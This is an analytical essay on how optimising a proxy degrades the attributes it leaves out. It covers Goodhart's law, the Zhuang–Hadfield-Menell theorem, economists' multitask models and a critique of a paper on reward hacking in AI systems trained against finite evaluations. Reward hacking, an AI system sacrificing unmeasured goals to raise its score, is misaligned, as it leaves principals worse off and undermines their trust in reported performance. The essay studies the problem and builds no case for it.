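# How optimising a proxy degrades what the proxy leaves out, and how the loss depends on the optimiser's reach

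## Proxies, unmeasured attributes and the reach of an optimiser

Proxy optimisation is the practice of raising a quantity that is easy to measure as a stand-in for something that is not. Schools raise test scores because they cannot directly measure how educated their pupils are, governments raise GDP as a stand-in for welfare, and engineers train AI systems on a reward signal that captures only part of what the engineers want. The proxy and the real aim usually rise together for a while. They diverge when the optimiser, meaning the person, institution or program raising the proxy, starts sacrificing things the proxy leaves out to raise it further. The damage depends partly on the optimiser's reach, which is how far it can reduce those things.

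*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophy paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, describes a university department that measures research success by its publication count and tries to maximise that count. At first research improves. But staff have limited time, and after a point each further paper makes the rest less original and significant. The count doesn't measure these qualities, so it keeps rising as the department floods journals with variations of the same paper and its research gets worse.

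The *principal* is whoever the optimiser works for. *True utility* is the function that scores a state of the world by everything the principal cares about. In this example, it is research success. The *proxy* is the function the principal tells the optimiser to increase, here the publication count. An *attribute* is one aspect of the world that affects true utility, written as a number, such as how many papers there are, how original they are or how significant they are. An attribute is *measured* if the proxy depends on it and *unmeasured* if not.

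Limited resources make some combinations of attributes impossible. The model Neth examines, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), represents this limit by a cost function $C$ that rises with every attribute. It also gives each attribute $i$ a lowest possible value $b_i$, its *floor*. The *feasible set* contains the states $s$ with $C(s) \le 0$ and $s_i \ge b_i$ for every $i$. In the department, the scarce resource is working time, and a paper is at the floor of significance when it adds nothing to what its readers already know.

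Neth also gives a numerical example. Here $x$ is the quantity of papers and $y$ is their significance (Neth calls them happiness and beauty). True utility is $x + y$, both floors are 0, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, so each further unit of either attribute uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The best feasible state has $x = y \approx 3.32$ and a true utility of about 6.64. An optimiser that raises only $x$ ends with $y$ at 0 and both $x$ and true utility at about 4.25.

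The corner is a poor place to end up because of *sensitivity*, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define as $\frac{\partial U}{\partial s_i}$ divided by $\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_i}$, or the change in true utility per unit of resource moved into or out of an attribute. At the state (4, 2), a little extra resource adds only a quarter as much $x$ as it would $y$, yet moving resource from $y$ to $x$ still raises the proxy. True utility is a plain sum here, so the difference in sensitivity comes entirely from the rising amount of resource each further unit needs. The same thing can happen when utility is *concave*, meaning that each further unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before.

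A publication count is a *subset proxy*, Neth's term for a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes that matter. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies *tradeoff proxies*, which depend on every attribute that matters but trade them off at the wrong rates. A department would be using a tradeoff proxy if it scored both the number and the significance of its papers but gave number too much weight.

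### Reach and optimisation pressure

An optimiser's reach over an unmeasured attribute is how far it can lower the attribute from its starting value. If attribute $k$ starts at $s_k^{(0)}$, and $T$ is the set of feasible states that the optimiser can produce, its reach over $k$ is $s_k^{(0)} - \min_{s \in T} s_k$. The reach is at most $s_k^{(0)} - b_k$, the starting value minus the floor.

The formal papers have no separate word for reach. They use an attribute's "lower bound" and assume that the optimiser can go wherever in the feasible set the proxy is highest. On that assumption, reach is the starting value minus the lower bound, so lowering the bound by one unit adds one unit of reach. Reach is smaller than this difference when something else holds the optimiser back. If a dean vetoes any paper below a certain standard, worthless papers remain possible in principle, so the lower bound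 is unchanged, but the department's reach shrinks to the gap between its present standard and the dean's. Reach also depends on the starting point. In Neth's case, an optimiser can take up to 3 units of $y$ if it begins at (3, 3), but only 2 if it begins at (2, 2).

*Optimisation pressure* is a separate quantity that measures how hard the optimiser searches for a higher proxy score. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quantifies it for programs that learn by trial and error to earn reward. One of the paper's two methods adds a bonus for acting randomly, with weight $\alpha$, and defines pressure as $e^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller bonus means a more single-minded pursuit of the proxy. Cross and colleagues use an optimising power $k$ that starts at zero. In their main example, an optimiser with power $k$ lands in state $x$ with probability proportional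 to $p(x)e^{k g(x)}$, where $p$ gives the probabilities before any optimisation and $g$ is the proxy. At $k = 0$ the probabilities are unchanged, and as $k$ grows they concentrate on the states with the highest score. Their model represents the available options separately, as a set of feasible attribute states.

An optimiser can search hard and still have little reach. Suppose a department at (3, 3) may do anything to raise its paper count except change the significance of its papers. It can search through every journal's turnaround times and every formatting trick, but its reach is zero, and the best it can do is use its spare resources to raise $x$ to about 3.58. True utility then rises from 6 to 6.58, which is nearly the maximum.

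Suppose a new head of department considers only two plans: leaving things alone, or cancelling every long project so that everyone can write short notes. The second plan leads to, say, (4, 0), which the resource limit allows. It has the higher count, so the head picks it, and true utility drops from 6 to 4. A perfect maximiser of the count would have left 4.25. Even someone who only weakly favoured higher counts would probably choose the destructive plan from these two. If both plans start out equally likely, the formula above gives it a probability of 73% at $k = 1$ and more than 99.99% at $k = 10$. No value of $k$ can produce that plan if it is not among the options.

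AI safety research has drawn this distinction since at least 2016. Taylor (2016) lists impact measures and mild optimisation as separate research problems. Impact measures would get a system to pursue its goals with minimal side effects, while mild optimisation would get it to stop once it had achieved its goal well enough. An entry on mild optimisation at LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, treats the two as complementary. Its example is a system told to paint one car pink while changing as little else as possible. Such a system might still try as hard as it could to drive its side effects towards zero, which could have bad consequences of its own.

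Many discussions nevertheless use one word for both. Neth draws true utility as a curve that rises and then falls with "optimization power", although in the underlying model the state of the world moves along a path towards the proxy's maximum. Using one word does little harm when the optimiser can reach any feasible state, because a longer search then also means a greater loss of the unmeasured attribute. The distinction matters a good deal for running experiments or designing safeguards, because either quantity can be changed while the other is held fixed.

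### Three claims about degradation

The claim that optimising a proxy "makes things worse" may mean that the unmeasured attribute falls, that true utility ends below the best attainable, or that true utility ends below where it started. The last is the strongest claim, and the sections below distinguish between the three.

An unmeasured attribute can fall without any loss of true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum there, but they note that this "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives an example where it is optimal. Let true utility be $x + 2y$, let the resource limit be $x + y \le 5$, and let the proxy be $y$. The optimiser reduces $x to its minimum and puts everything into $y$. The principal would have done the same, since a unit of $y$ is worth twice as much as a unit of $x$ and uses the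 same amount of the resource.

For the other two claims Neth has names. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best attainable true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum, and *actual proxy loss* is the starting true utility minus that same figure. The start is itself attainable, so an actual loss always implies an ideal loss at least as large. The reverse fails, as the case with the limit of 20 shows:

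| Start | True utility at start | Peak on the way | At the proxy's maximum | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 | 6.64 |

The ideal loss is about 2.4 from either start, but the actual loss is 1.75 for the department that began at (3, 3), and the one that began at (2, 2) has gained 0.25. Someone deciding whether to switch the optimiser on needs the actual loss. If they could pay to measure true utility properly, they should compare the price with the ideal loss.

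The peaks in the table depend on the assumption that the optimiser uses up spare resources before it changes $y$. On that path both departments overoptimise, meaning that they raise the proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall, but one of them still ends with more true utility than it started with. So a drop from the peak does not establish a net loss. Karwowski and colleagues measured this drop and found one in 19.3% of their experiments in small simulated environments, but some of those runs may well have finished above their starting point.

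Other papers use different definitions. Cross and colleagues call a proxy $\eta$-catastrophic if unlimited optimising power is guaranteed to bring expected true utility to $\eta$ or lower. Since $\eta$ can be anything from just under the best attainable value down to the worst, "catastrophic" covers a mild shortfall as well as ruin. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the effect weak when the expected value of the goal stays below its maximum and strong when it goes to its minimum. Neither definition depends on the starting point, so a department that got somewhat better and one that got somewhat worse could both be weak cases.

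In real institutions, it can be hard to establish even that the unmeasured attribute fell. In the mid-1990s, Australian universities began to receive research funds under a formula that included publication counts, and many passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had earned it. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that the country's share of a major citation index rose by 25% in a decade, while its relative citation impact fell from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* reported that publications increased most in lower-impact journals.

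This looks like Neth's department on a national scale, but van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*, redid the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's main conclusions. The slide to tenth place was complete by 1993, before any money was distributed under the formula, which already gave some reason to doubt those conclusions. Even if the formula did cause the lower rank, that would show only that Australian papers did worse relative to other countries' papers, not that Australian research as a whole was worth less than before.

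### Where a missing attribute fits in Goodhart's law

All of this falls under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

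- Regressional: choosing states with a high proxy score also selects for whatever noise separates the proxy from the goal, so the goal comes out lower than the score suggests.
- Extremal: selection pushes the world into a region where the relationship that held under ordinary conditions no longer does.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher changes the grades and leaves the learning as it was.
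- Adversarial: an agent with different goals causes the collapse, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

A missing attribute mainly involves the extremal and causal mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a goal with several causes, only some of which are related to the metric. They class the resulting failures as regressional or extremal if the regulator only selects among states, since a causal failure requires it to intervene. An optimiser that moves resources from one attribute to another is intervening. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates the difference this makes with the old story of Soviet factories that had to meet a target for the number of nails. Adding machines affects only the number of nails, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. The shape of the mould affects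 both number and size, so choosing a mould by the count leads to tiny, useless nails.

The extremal part comes from the edge of the feasible set. While the factory has spare resources, it can make more nails without making worse ones, and the count looks like a good proxy. At the edge, it can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real systems are already near the edge because people first make the improvements that require no trade-offs, though a needlessly perfectionist factory could still benefit for a while from a push for more nails.

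According to the same post, when a proxy differs from the goal only by unrelated noise, pushing harder on it still improves the goal on average under a wide range of assumptions. This is one reason to sympathise with *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which doubts that the original law was about the regressional mechanism and also finds the adversarial category too broad to be of much use. The adversarial mechanism does apply when the optimiser is a separate party with its own aims, such as a university that wants the funding and has no particular stake in the count. Raising the score still reduces the unmeasured attribute, but that party also has an independent reason to look for attributes that nobody measures.

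## Why a proxy optimiser takes from what it does not measure

An optimiser lowers attributes that its proxy leaves out because they use up resources that could raise the proxy instead. It can do this without any hostility towards those attributes, or even any knowledge of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this claim, and economists made a closely related one about three decades earlier.

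### The exchange argument

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and true utility $U$ rises strictly with each of them. The principal gives a robot a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises strictly with each of those. A cost function $C$ limits which states the robot can produce. It is continuous and rises strictly with all $L$ attributes.

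The robot starts at $s^{(0)}$ and changes the world gradually, along a path $s^{(t)}$ that stays feasible. The proxy must eventually approach the highest value the feasible set allows. How the robot chooses its path is otherwise unspecified, so it may go straight to its destination or wander.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the proxy. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two.

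Theorem 1 generalises this. If the path converges to a state $s^*$, then every unmeasured attribute $k$ is at its floor there, so $s^*_k = b_k$. The proof is an argument about one small exchange:

1. Suppose the path settles at a state $s^*$ where some unmeasured attribute $k$ is still above its floor.
2. Lower $k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. This frees some of the resource, because $C$ rises strictly in $k$, and it leaves the proxy unchanged.
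3. Spend what this frees on a measured attribute $j$. Since $C$ is continuous, $j$ can rise by some $\delta > 0$ without breaking the limit.
4. The proxy is now higher than at $s^*$. But the path was supposed to approach the highest feasible score, so it can't have settled at $s^*$.

The argument holds even when the optimiser gains very little from the exchange. In the department whose papers $x$ and their significance $y$ obey $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, giving up one unit of significance at (4, 2) adds about 0.17 units of papers. Giving up the last unit adds less than 0.08. A department that maximises its paper count makes both trades, and would still make them if the gains were a thousand times smaller.

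The proof does not use true utility. Neth points out that the theorem requires only that the proxy be strictly increasing, so it would hold even if the principal were indifferent to attribute $k$ or disliked it. The theorem establishes where the resources go, but whether the principal loses as a result depends on what the attributes are worth, including how quickly their returns diminish. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. One department might reach the minimum level of significance in a month while another halves its remaining significance once a century, and both would satisfy the theorem.

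### When the exchange is unavailable

The proof depends most on the premise that all the attributes compete for one resource. Suppose papers use up staff time, while the upkeep of the department's building is paid for by a grant that can't be spent on anything else. Letting the roof leak then produces no extra papers, and the proof fails at its third step. The department has no reason to run the building down or to look after it, so the state of the roof depends on whoever else is responsible for it.

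The recommendation example meets this premise only when attributes are above zero. A sum of squares falls as an attribute rises from −5 to 0, so lowering diversity below zero would use up the resource instead of freeing it. Even with a floor of −50, the system would stop lowering diversity at zero.

The exchange also fails when the unmeasured attribute helps to produce the measured one. Let $y$ be the hours a week that staff spend discussing each other's work, and suppose the department can publish at most $10 + 4y - y^2$ papers a year. More discussion raises this limit until it peaks at 14 papers with two hours, so an optimiser that maximises only the paper count chooses two hours. If true utility is $x + 2y$, where $x$ is the number of papers, the principal would prefer three hours and 13 papers. The optimiser chooses less discussion than the principal wants, but does not cut it to zero.

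The fourth step fails if the proxy has a ceiling. If the department only has to publish 12 papers, a thirteenth adds nothing to its score, and it can reach 12 with anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.4 hours of discussion.

The theorem describes only the end of the optimisation path. If someone switches the optimiser off earlier, the unmeasured attribute could be anywhere between its floor and the top of its feasible range. It may well be untouched if the optimiser uses spare resources first. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that raises a measured attribute at a tiny rate $\varepsilon$ while lowering an unmeasured one at the enormous rate $1/\varepsilon$. The proxy rises throughout, yet the only safe time to switch this robot off is before it starts. To get a better guarantee, they have to assume that the robot is efficient, meaning roughly that it disturbs no attribute more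 than its proxy score requires.

Finally, the second step assumes that the optimiser can lower $k$. If something stops it short of the floor, the same argument applies to the lowest level it can reach. When the dean vetoes weak papers, for example, significance falls only to the dean's standard.

Neth quotes an earlier, informal version of the idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that such an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The theorem shows that this always happens when its premises hold, but many real institutions satisfy those premises only in part.

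### The multitask model in economics

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in economics' principal-agent tradition, which studies how to reward someone using imperfect measures. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) is the classic treatment of jobs with several tasks. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill the basic skills in the tests.

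In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks. The principal pays a salary plus a commission on whatever it can measure, and the agent maximises pay minus the personal cost of the effort. In the starkest case, the agent is a builder whose cost depends only on total hours worked. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worthless. Under any bonus for punctuality, however small, moving an hour from detail to speed raises the builder's pay and leaves the cost of effort unchanged, so the builder spends no time on detail. This is the exchange from Theorem 1, with working hours as the resource.

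Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the homeowner should pay a flat fee. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and that someone who gains nothing from either task will divide their time between the two as the principal asks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no equivalent of the flat fee, because multiplying its proxy by a thousandth doesn't move the maximum.

When the tasks compete less directly, the best commission depends on how effort on one changes the cost of effort on the other. Write $c_{12}$ for the effect of effort on task 1 on the marginal cost of task 2, and $c_{22}$ for how fast that marginal cost rises with task 2 itself. If only task 1 is measurable and risk plays no part, the best commission on it is

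$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task. An extra hour on task 1 changes the effort on task 2 by $-c_{12}/c_{22}$ hours, and the commission takes account of that side effect. If the tasks compete, $c_{12}$ is positive and the commission should be lower, possibly even negative. If teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, $c_{12}$ is negative and the commission should be higher than $B_1$.

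When $c_{12} = 0$, the tasks don't interact. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), gives the example of a salesperson responsible for both the quantity sold and the firm's reputation. If the costs are separate, the firm can pay the full commission on sales without drawing effort away from its reputation.

These interactions have this effect only if they are in the agent's costs. Holmström and Milgrom stress that complementarity in the principal's benefits from the tasks has no similar effect. Discussion survived in the department above because it helped to produce papers, and would not have survived just because the principal wanted both.

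### Wang and Huang's application to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems trained against an evaluation. They start from five axioms that they regard as undeniable: the quality of the work has several attributes, the evaluation covers only some of them, the system responds to the evaluation, the system's effort is finite, and tools that interact create new attributes of quality.

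Their main result also needs an assumption that is much easier to deny. They suppose that the system behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the attributes, with *effective weights*

$$\tilde w_i = (1-\lambda)\,w_i + \lambda\,r_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the principal's weight on attribute $i$, and $r_i$ is the evaluation's weight on it, which is positive if the attribute is measured and zero if it is not. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's aims, drives behaviour. It is the same for every attribute, although training might instil accuracy well and brevity badly. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$ with diminishing returns, and zero effort produces zero quality.

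The proof compares the ratios $\tilde w_i / w_i$. The ratio is $1-\lambda$ for an unmeasured attribute and always higher for a measured one. The system equalises the weighted return on effort across attributes. So if one unmeasured attribute received at least as much effort as the principal would choose, every other unmeasured attribute would too, and every measured one would receive more than the principal would choose. The total would then exceed the budget. Every unmeasured attribute therefore receives less than the principal would choose, provided that each attribute gets some effort in both allocations.

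For example, suppose there are 100 units of effort to divide between one measured and one unmeasured attribute, the quality of each is the square root of the effort it receives, and $w_1 = w_2 = r_1 = 1$. The principal would split the effort 50–50. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the system splits it 80–20 in favour of the measured attribute, and with $\lambda = 0.9$ about 99–1. The unmeasured attribute reaches zero only at $\lambda = 1$, when the principal's own aims have no influence. This case corresponds to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot.

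Wang and Huang call the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ the *distortion index* and propose computing it before deployment, with $r_i$ taken from the gradients of the reward model (the program that scores outputs during training) and $w_i$ from experts or user studies. Their claim that a measured attribute gets too little effort if its index is below 1 is wrong in general. With a fixed budget and two attributes, one of them unmeasured, the unmeasured one gets too little effort, so the measured one must get too much. In the example (with $\lambda = 0.5$), lowering $r_1$ to 0.8 gives the measured attribute an index of 0.9, but it still receives 76 units instead of 50. Their reasoning does support the weaker claim that the attribute with the lowest index gets too little effort.

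The software library *reward-lens* (2026) implements a different index under the same name. It scores each attribute by how poorly a set of test comparisons covers it, without using the principal's weights. A high score means the attribute is at risk.

The fifth axiom leads to the argument about tools. With $T$ tools, Wang and Huang assume at least one attribute of quality for each tool and one more for each pair that interacts. If one pair in ten interacts, 20 tools give at least 39 attributes and 100 tools give at least 595. An evaluation that covers one attribute per tool covers at most 51% of the attributes with 20 tools and 17% with 100. Coverage tends to zero as $T$ grows if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than $T^2$. Wang and Huang assume that it does, arguing that adding a tool is cheap but testing it against every existing tool is not.

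They then infer that the distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, but the main result they cite for this only compares one system with its own ideal, not two levels of coverage. If nothing is measured, the effective weights are all $(1-\lambda)w_i$, in the same proportions as the true weights, and the distortion disappears. The loss can also shrink with coverage when something is still measured. The system in the example loses 5.1% of the best attainable utility with one measured attribute out of two, but 0.5% with one out of a hundred and every weight as before. The loss would grow if the evaluation put ever more weight on the one attribute it covers, but that would be a further assumption.

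The effect of optimising a single overall score depends on which attributes the score depends on and the rates at which it trades them. Wang and Huang argue that such a score can't cover every interaction at once, because it is one dimension of feedback however complicated the evaluator is. This argument fails because true utility is also a single number, and a system that maximised it would do exactly what the principal wants. A score that depends on all the attributes is a tradeoff proxy, which, as Cross and colleagues note, falls outside Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result too.

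### Neglect and extraction

In Wang and Huang's model, the worst an agent can do to an attribute is put no effort into it, which yields zero quality. An agent that starts with no work done therefore can't leave the principal worse off than before. This means their theorem establishes an ideal loss, measured against the best attainable outcome, not an actual loss.

Holmström and Milgrom warn that paying workers by the piece may lead them to abuse shared equipment. But in their formal model of an employer's asset, the asset's expected change in value is zero when the worker takes no care of it and positive otherwise, so the worker has no way to damage it for gain.

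Both models describe *neglect*, in which the agent withholds effort and the attribute falls no lower than zero effort leaves it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can also *extract*, which means converting an existing stock of an unmeasured attribute into a higher proxy score. For example, a machine whose condition is 100 might fall to 60 within a year if nobody services it. If the factory strips it for parts to keep other machines running, it can fall to 0 in an afternoon. Over that year, an optimiser that can only neglect the machine has a reach of 40, while one that can also strip it has a reach of 100. The difference matters most over short periods, because after several years without servicing the machine may be worthless anyway.

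Holmström describes a scandal that looks like extraction. Branch managers at the US bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts for customers without telling them. Measured sales rose, but the accounts brought in only about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström considers the damage to its reputation by far the largest loss. The managers exploited trust that the bank already had, whereas poor service would have worn its reputation down gradually. But the case fits extraction only loosely, because the managers gained from the accounts and not from the loss of trust, and in Holmström's own two-task model the manipulation is worthless to the principal rather than harmful.

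Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's cost function makes extraction unusually easy. Because $C$ depends only on the current state, lowering an attribute frees exactly as much resource as raising it by the same amount would use. Real resources can seldom be recovered so fully. Felling a forest yields timber, for example, but doesn't give back the decades it took to grow. Theorem 1 requires only that lowering the attribute frees some resource, which the optimiser can then use to raise what the proxy measures. If nothing is recoverable, the optimiser can gain only by no longer maintaining the attribute, and it gains nothing by pushing the attribute lower than neglect would.

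## How concave utility turns the trade into a loss

An optimiser can recover water in full, since a litre kept from one use is available for another. Suppose a town's reservoir supplies two units of water a day, one to the fields and one to the taps. The town tells the reservoir's manager to maximise the water that reaches the fields, and nobody measures what reaches the taps. By Theorem 1, a manager who can move the water freely ends up sending all of it to the fields. How much the town loses depends on how the value of water changes as each use gets more or less of it.

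The first litres from a tap are for drinking and the last are for washing cars. Crops also gain more from the first watering than from the tenth. If $x$ is the water going to the fields, $y$ is the water going to the taps, and the town values both in the same way, true utility is $g(x) + g(y)$ for some concave function $g$. When the manager moves $r$ units from the taps to the fields, true utility changes by

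$$\Delta(r) = g(1+r) + g(1-r) - 2g(1).$$

As the fields' water supply rises from $1$ to $1+r$, each extra litre is worth less than the one before, and as the taps' supply falls from $1$ to $1-r$, each lost litre is worth more. Every litre moved is therefore worth less in the fields than it was in the taps.

Economists often use a form of $g$ called isoelastic utility, in which a single number $e$ sets how quickly returns diminish:

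$$g(s) = \frac{s^{1-e} - 1}{1-e}, \qquad \text{or } g(s) = \ln s \text{ when } e = 1.$$

A little more water is then worth $s^{-e}$ per unit to a use that already has $s$ units. If the use has 1% more water, the next unit is worth about $e$% less. At $e = 0$, returns do not diminish. The changes below are illustrative calculations, not measurements of a real reservoir.

| $e$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.9$ | $r = 0.99$ | $r = 1$ |
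|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.005 | −0.136 | −0.611 | −0.979 | −1.172 |
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.288 | −1.661 | −3.917 | no limit |
| 2 | −0.020 | −0.667 | −8.526 | −98.503 | no limit |

The losses on the left are tiny because the first litre moved is worth almost the same in both places. For small $r$, $g(1+r)$ is about $g(1) + g'(1)r + \tfrac12 g''(1)r^2$, and $g(1-r)$ is the same with the sign of the middle term reversed. The middle terms cancel, which leaves

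$$\Delta(r) \approx g''(1)\,r^2 = -e\,r^2.$$

For small moves, the loss therefore grows with the square of $r$, so moving twice as much water does four times the damage. For larger moves the loss grows faster: with $e = 1$, moving nine times as much water (0.9 units instead of 0.1) multiplies it by about 165. A manager who takes a tenth of the tap water and sees no noticeable harm has therefore learnt very little about the harm from taking nine tenths.

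As the taps run dry, $g(s)$ approaches $-1/(1-e)$ if $e$ is below 1, and falls without limit if $e$ is 1 or more. With $e = 1$, each tenfold cut in the remaining tap water lowers $g(s)$ by roughly another 2.3. With $e = 2$, each tenfold cut makes the total loss more than ten times as large. Values below 1 suit things the principal could do without, such as ornamental fountains, and values of 1 or more suit things like drinking water. Economists' estimates of $e$ for people's own income are mostly between 1 and 2, but everyone they studied had some income, so the estimates are weak evidence about what the last unit of anything is worth.

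Rows of the table are also a little awkward to compare, because utility has no natural unit. A fairer comparison is to find the equal supply to both uses that the town would like exactly as much as the actual split. At $r = 0.9$ this is 0.72 units each for $e = 0.5$, 0.44 for $e = 1$ and 0.19 for $e = 2$. In the last case the reservoir still supplies two units a day, but the town is as badly off as if it had lost about four fifths of the water and shared the rest evenly. At $r = 1$ the figure is 0.5 for $e = 0.5$ and zero for the other two.

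### Starting out of balance

The town above began at its best split, so the manager could only do harm. In practice, a principal often picks a proxy because what it measures is in short supply. Suppose instead that the fields start with 0.5 units and the taps with 1.5, and that utility is logarithmic ($e = 1$). Moving $r$ units from the taps to the fields then changes true utility by $\ln\frac{(0.5+r)(1.5-r)}{0.75}$.

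| Moved to the fields ($r$) | Fields | Taps | Change in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.223 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +0.288 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.539 |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 | −1.373 |
| 1.49 | 1.99 | 0.01 | −3.629 |

True utility rises until $r = 0.5$, falls back to its starting value at $r = 1$, and then falls without limit as $r$ approaches 1.5. This is the rise-then-fall curve common in discussions of Goodhart's law. The decline begins at $r = 0.5$ because beyond that point water would do more good outside the fields. The proxy still measures the water in the fields as accurately as before, and the manager still behaves the same way.

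Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if raising it also raises true utility in some neighbourhood of the starting state. The fields' supply is locally valid from this start, so anyone who checked it against true utility during the first half unit would have seen both rise. They would have had good grounds for letting the manager continue, even though doing so would have been a mistake.

If the fields had started with 1.5 units and the taps with 0.5, optimising the proxy would have reduced utility from the first litre. Moving 0.1 units from the taps to the fields at that point reduces utility by 0.159, about sixteen times as much as the same move from an even split. So the rule that small losses grow with the square of $r$ holds only when the start is balanced. If the principal has neglected the unmeasured attribute for years, the loss should be roughly proportional to $r$ from the beginning.

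### Sensitivity and the turning point

The turning point depends on the two attributes' sensitivities, $S_x$ and $S_y$, meaning how much true utility changes per unit of resource moved into or out of each. If the optimiser frees a small amount of the resource, $dc$, by lowering the unmeasured attribute $y$ and spends it on the measured attribute $x$, true utility changes by

$$dU = (S_x - S_y)\,dc.$$

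True utility rises while the measured attribute is more sensitive than the unmeasured one, and falls once it is less sensitive. In the reservoir, one unit of water is one unit of resource, so with logarithmic utility the sensitivities are $1/x$ and $1/y$. At the unbalanced start they are 2 for the fields and 0.67 for the taps, and both are 1 when true utility peaks. By $r = 1.4$ they are 0.53 and 10, so each further litre lowers the taps' utility by about 19 times as much as it raises the fields'. The manager keeps moving water because the proxy still goes up.

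Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe sensitivity as "how much the human cares about attribute i in the current state", so it can change with the state even though the town's values don't. They also prove a result about the rising part of the curve. Suppose the proxy contains the attributes with strictly the highest sensitivity at the start, and scores them as true utility would if all the others stayed fixed. Then an efficient optimiser that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as it stays close enough to the start. The result covers the unbalanced reservoir but not the balanced one, where the sensitivities are tied. They don't give a figure for how close the optimiser must stay.

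A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that nobody can rank attributes by sensitivity without knowing both true utility and the cost function. A principal who knew true utility could use it as the proxy and avoid the problem. The objection seems right for a complicated system with thousands of attributes, but too strong in general. A town can often tell that its fields are too dry without being able to write a utility function for water. It is less likely to notice when the fields are no longer too dry, particularly if nobody is monitoring the taps.

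### Rising costs can do the same work

None of this requires concave utility, as Neth's department has already shown. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute overoptimisation to "either decreasing marginal utility or increasing opportunity cost", and either one makes an attribute's sensitivity fall as the attribute rises.

The content-recommendation example has only the second effect. True utility there is the sum of the four attributes, so the tenth unit of ad revenue adds as much utility as the first. But the sum of the attributes' squares is capped at 100, so each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the resource than the last. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the resource, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. True utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5, and it falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement take the whole resource.

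Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system begins with a chronological or random ranking, which leaves diversity and well-being high. In their plot true utility then rises, levels off and falls. Simple numbers reproduce the shape. Let revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16, and let the system shift resources evenly from the second pair to the first:

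| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 7 each | 16 |
| 5 each | 5 each | 20 |
| 7 each | 1 each | 16 |
| 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 |

In the last step, the system trades the one remaining unit each of diversity and well-being for 0.07 units each of revenue and engagement.

The damage depends on how much the proxy leaves out. Optimising a proxy that sums $J$ of the four attributes yields a true utility of $10\sqrt{J}$, which is 17.3 for three attributes and 10 for one. Leaving out one of the four attributes therefore lowers true utility 13% below the best attainable total.

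This system never pushes diversity or well-being below zero, so the total cannot end below 14.1, however low the floors are. Neth's limit for the department, $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, has no such stopping point, because lowering $x$ always reduces $2^x$ and so leaves room to raise $y$.

Linear utility also seems to limit the loss in a way that concave utility does not. If a unit of diversity is always worth 1, giving up $r$ units can't reduce utility by more than $r$. But with logarithmic utility, the last hundredth of a unit of tap water is worth more than any amount of irrigation.

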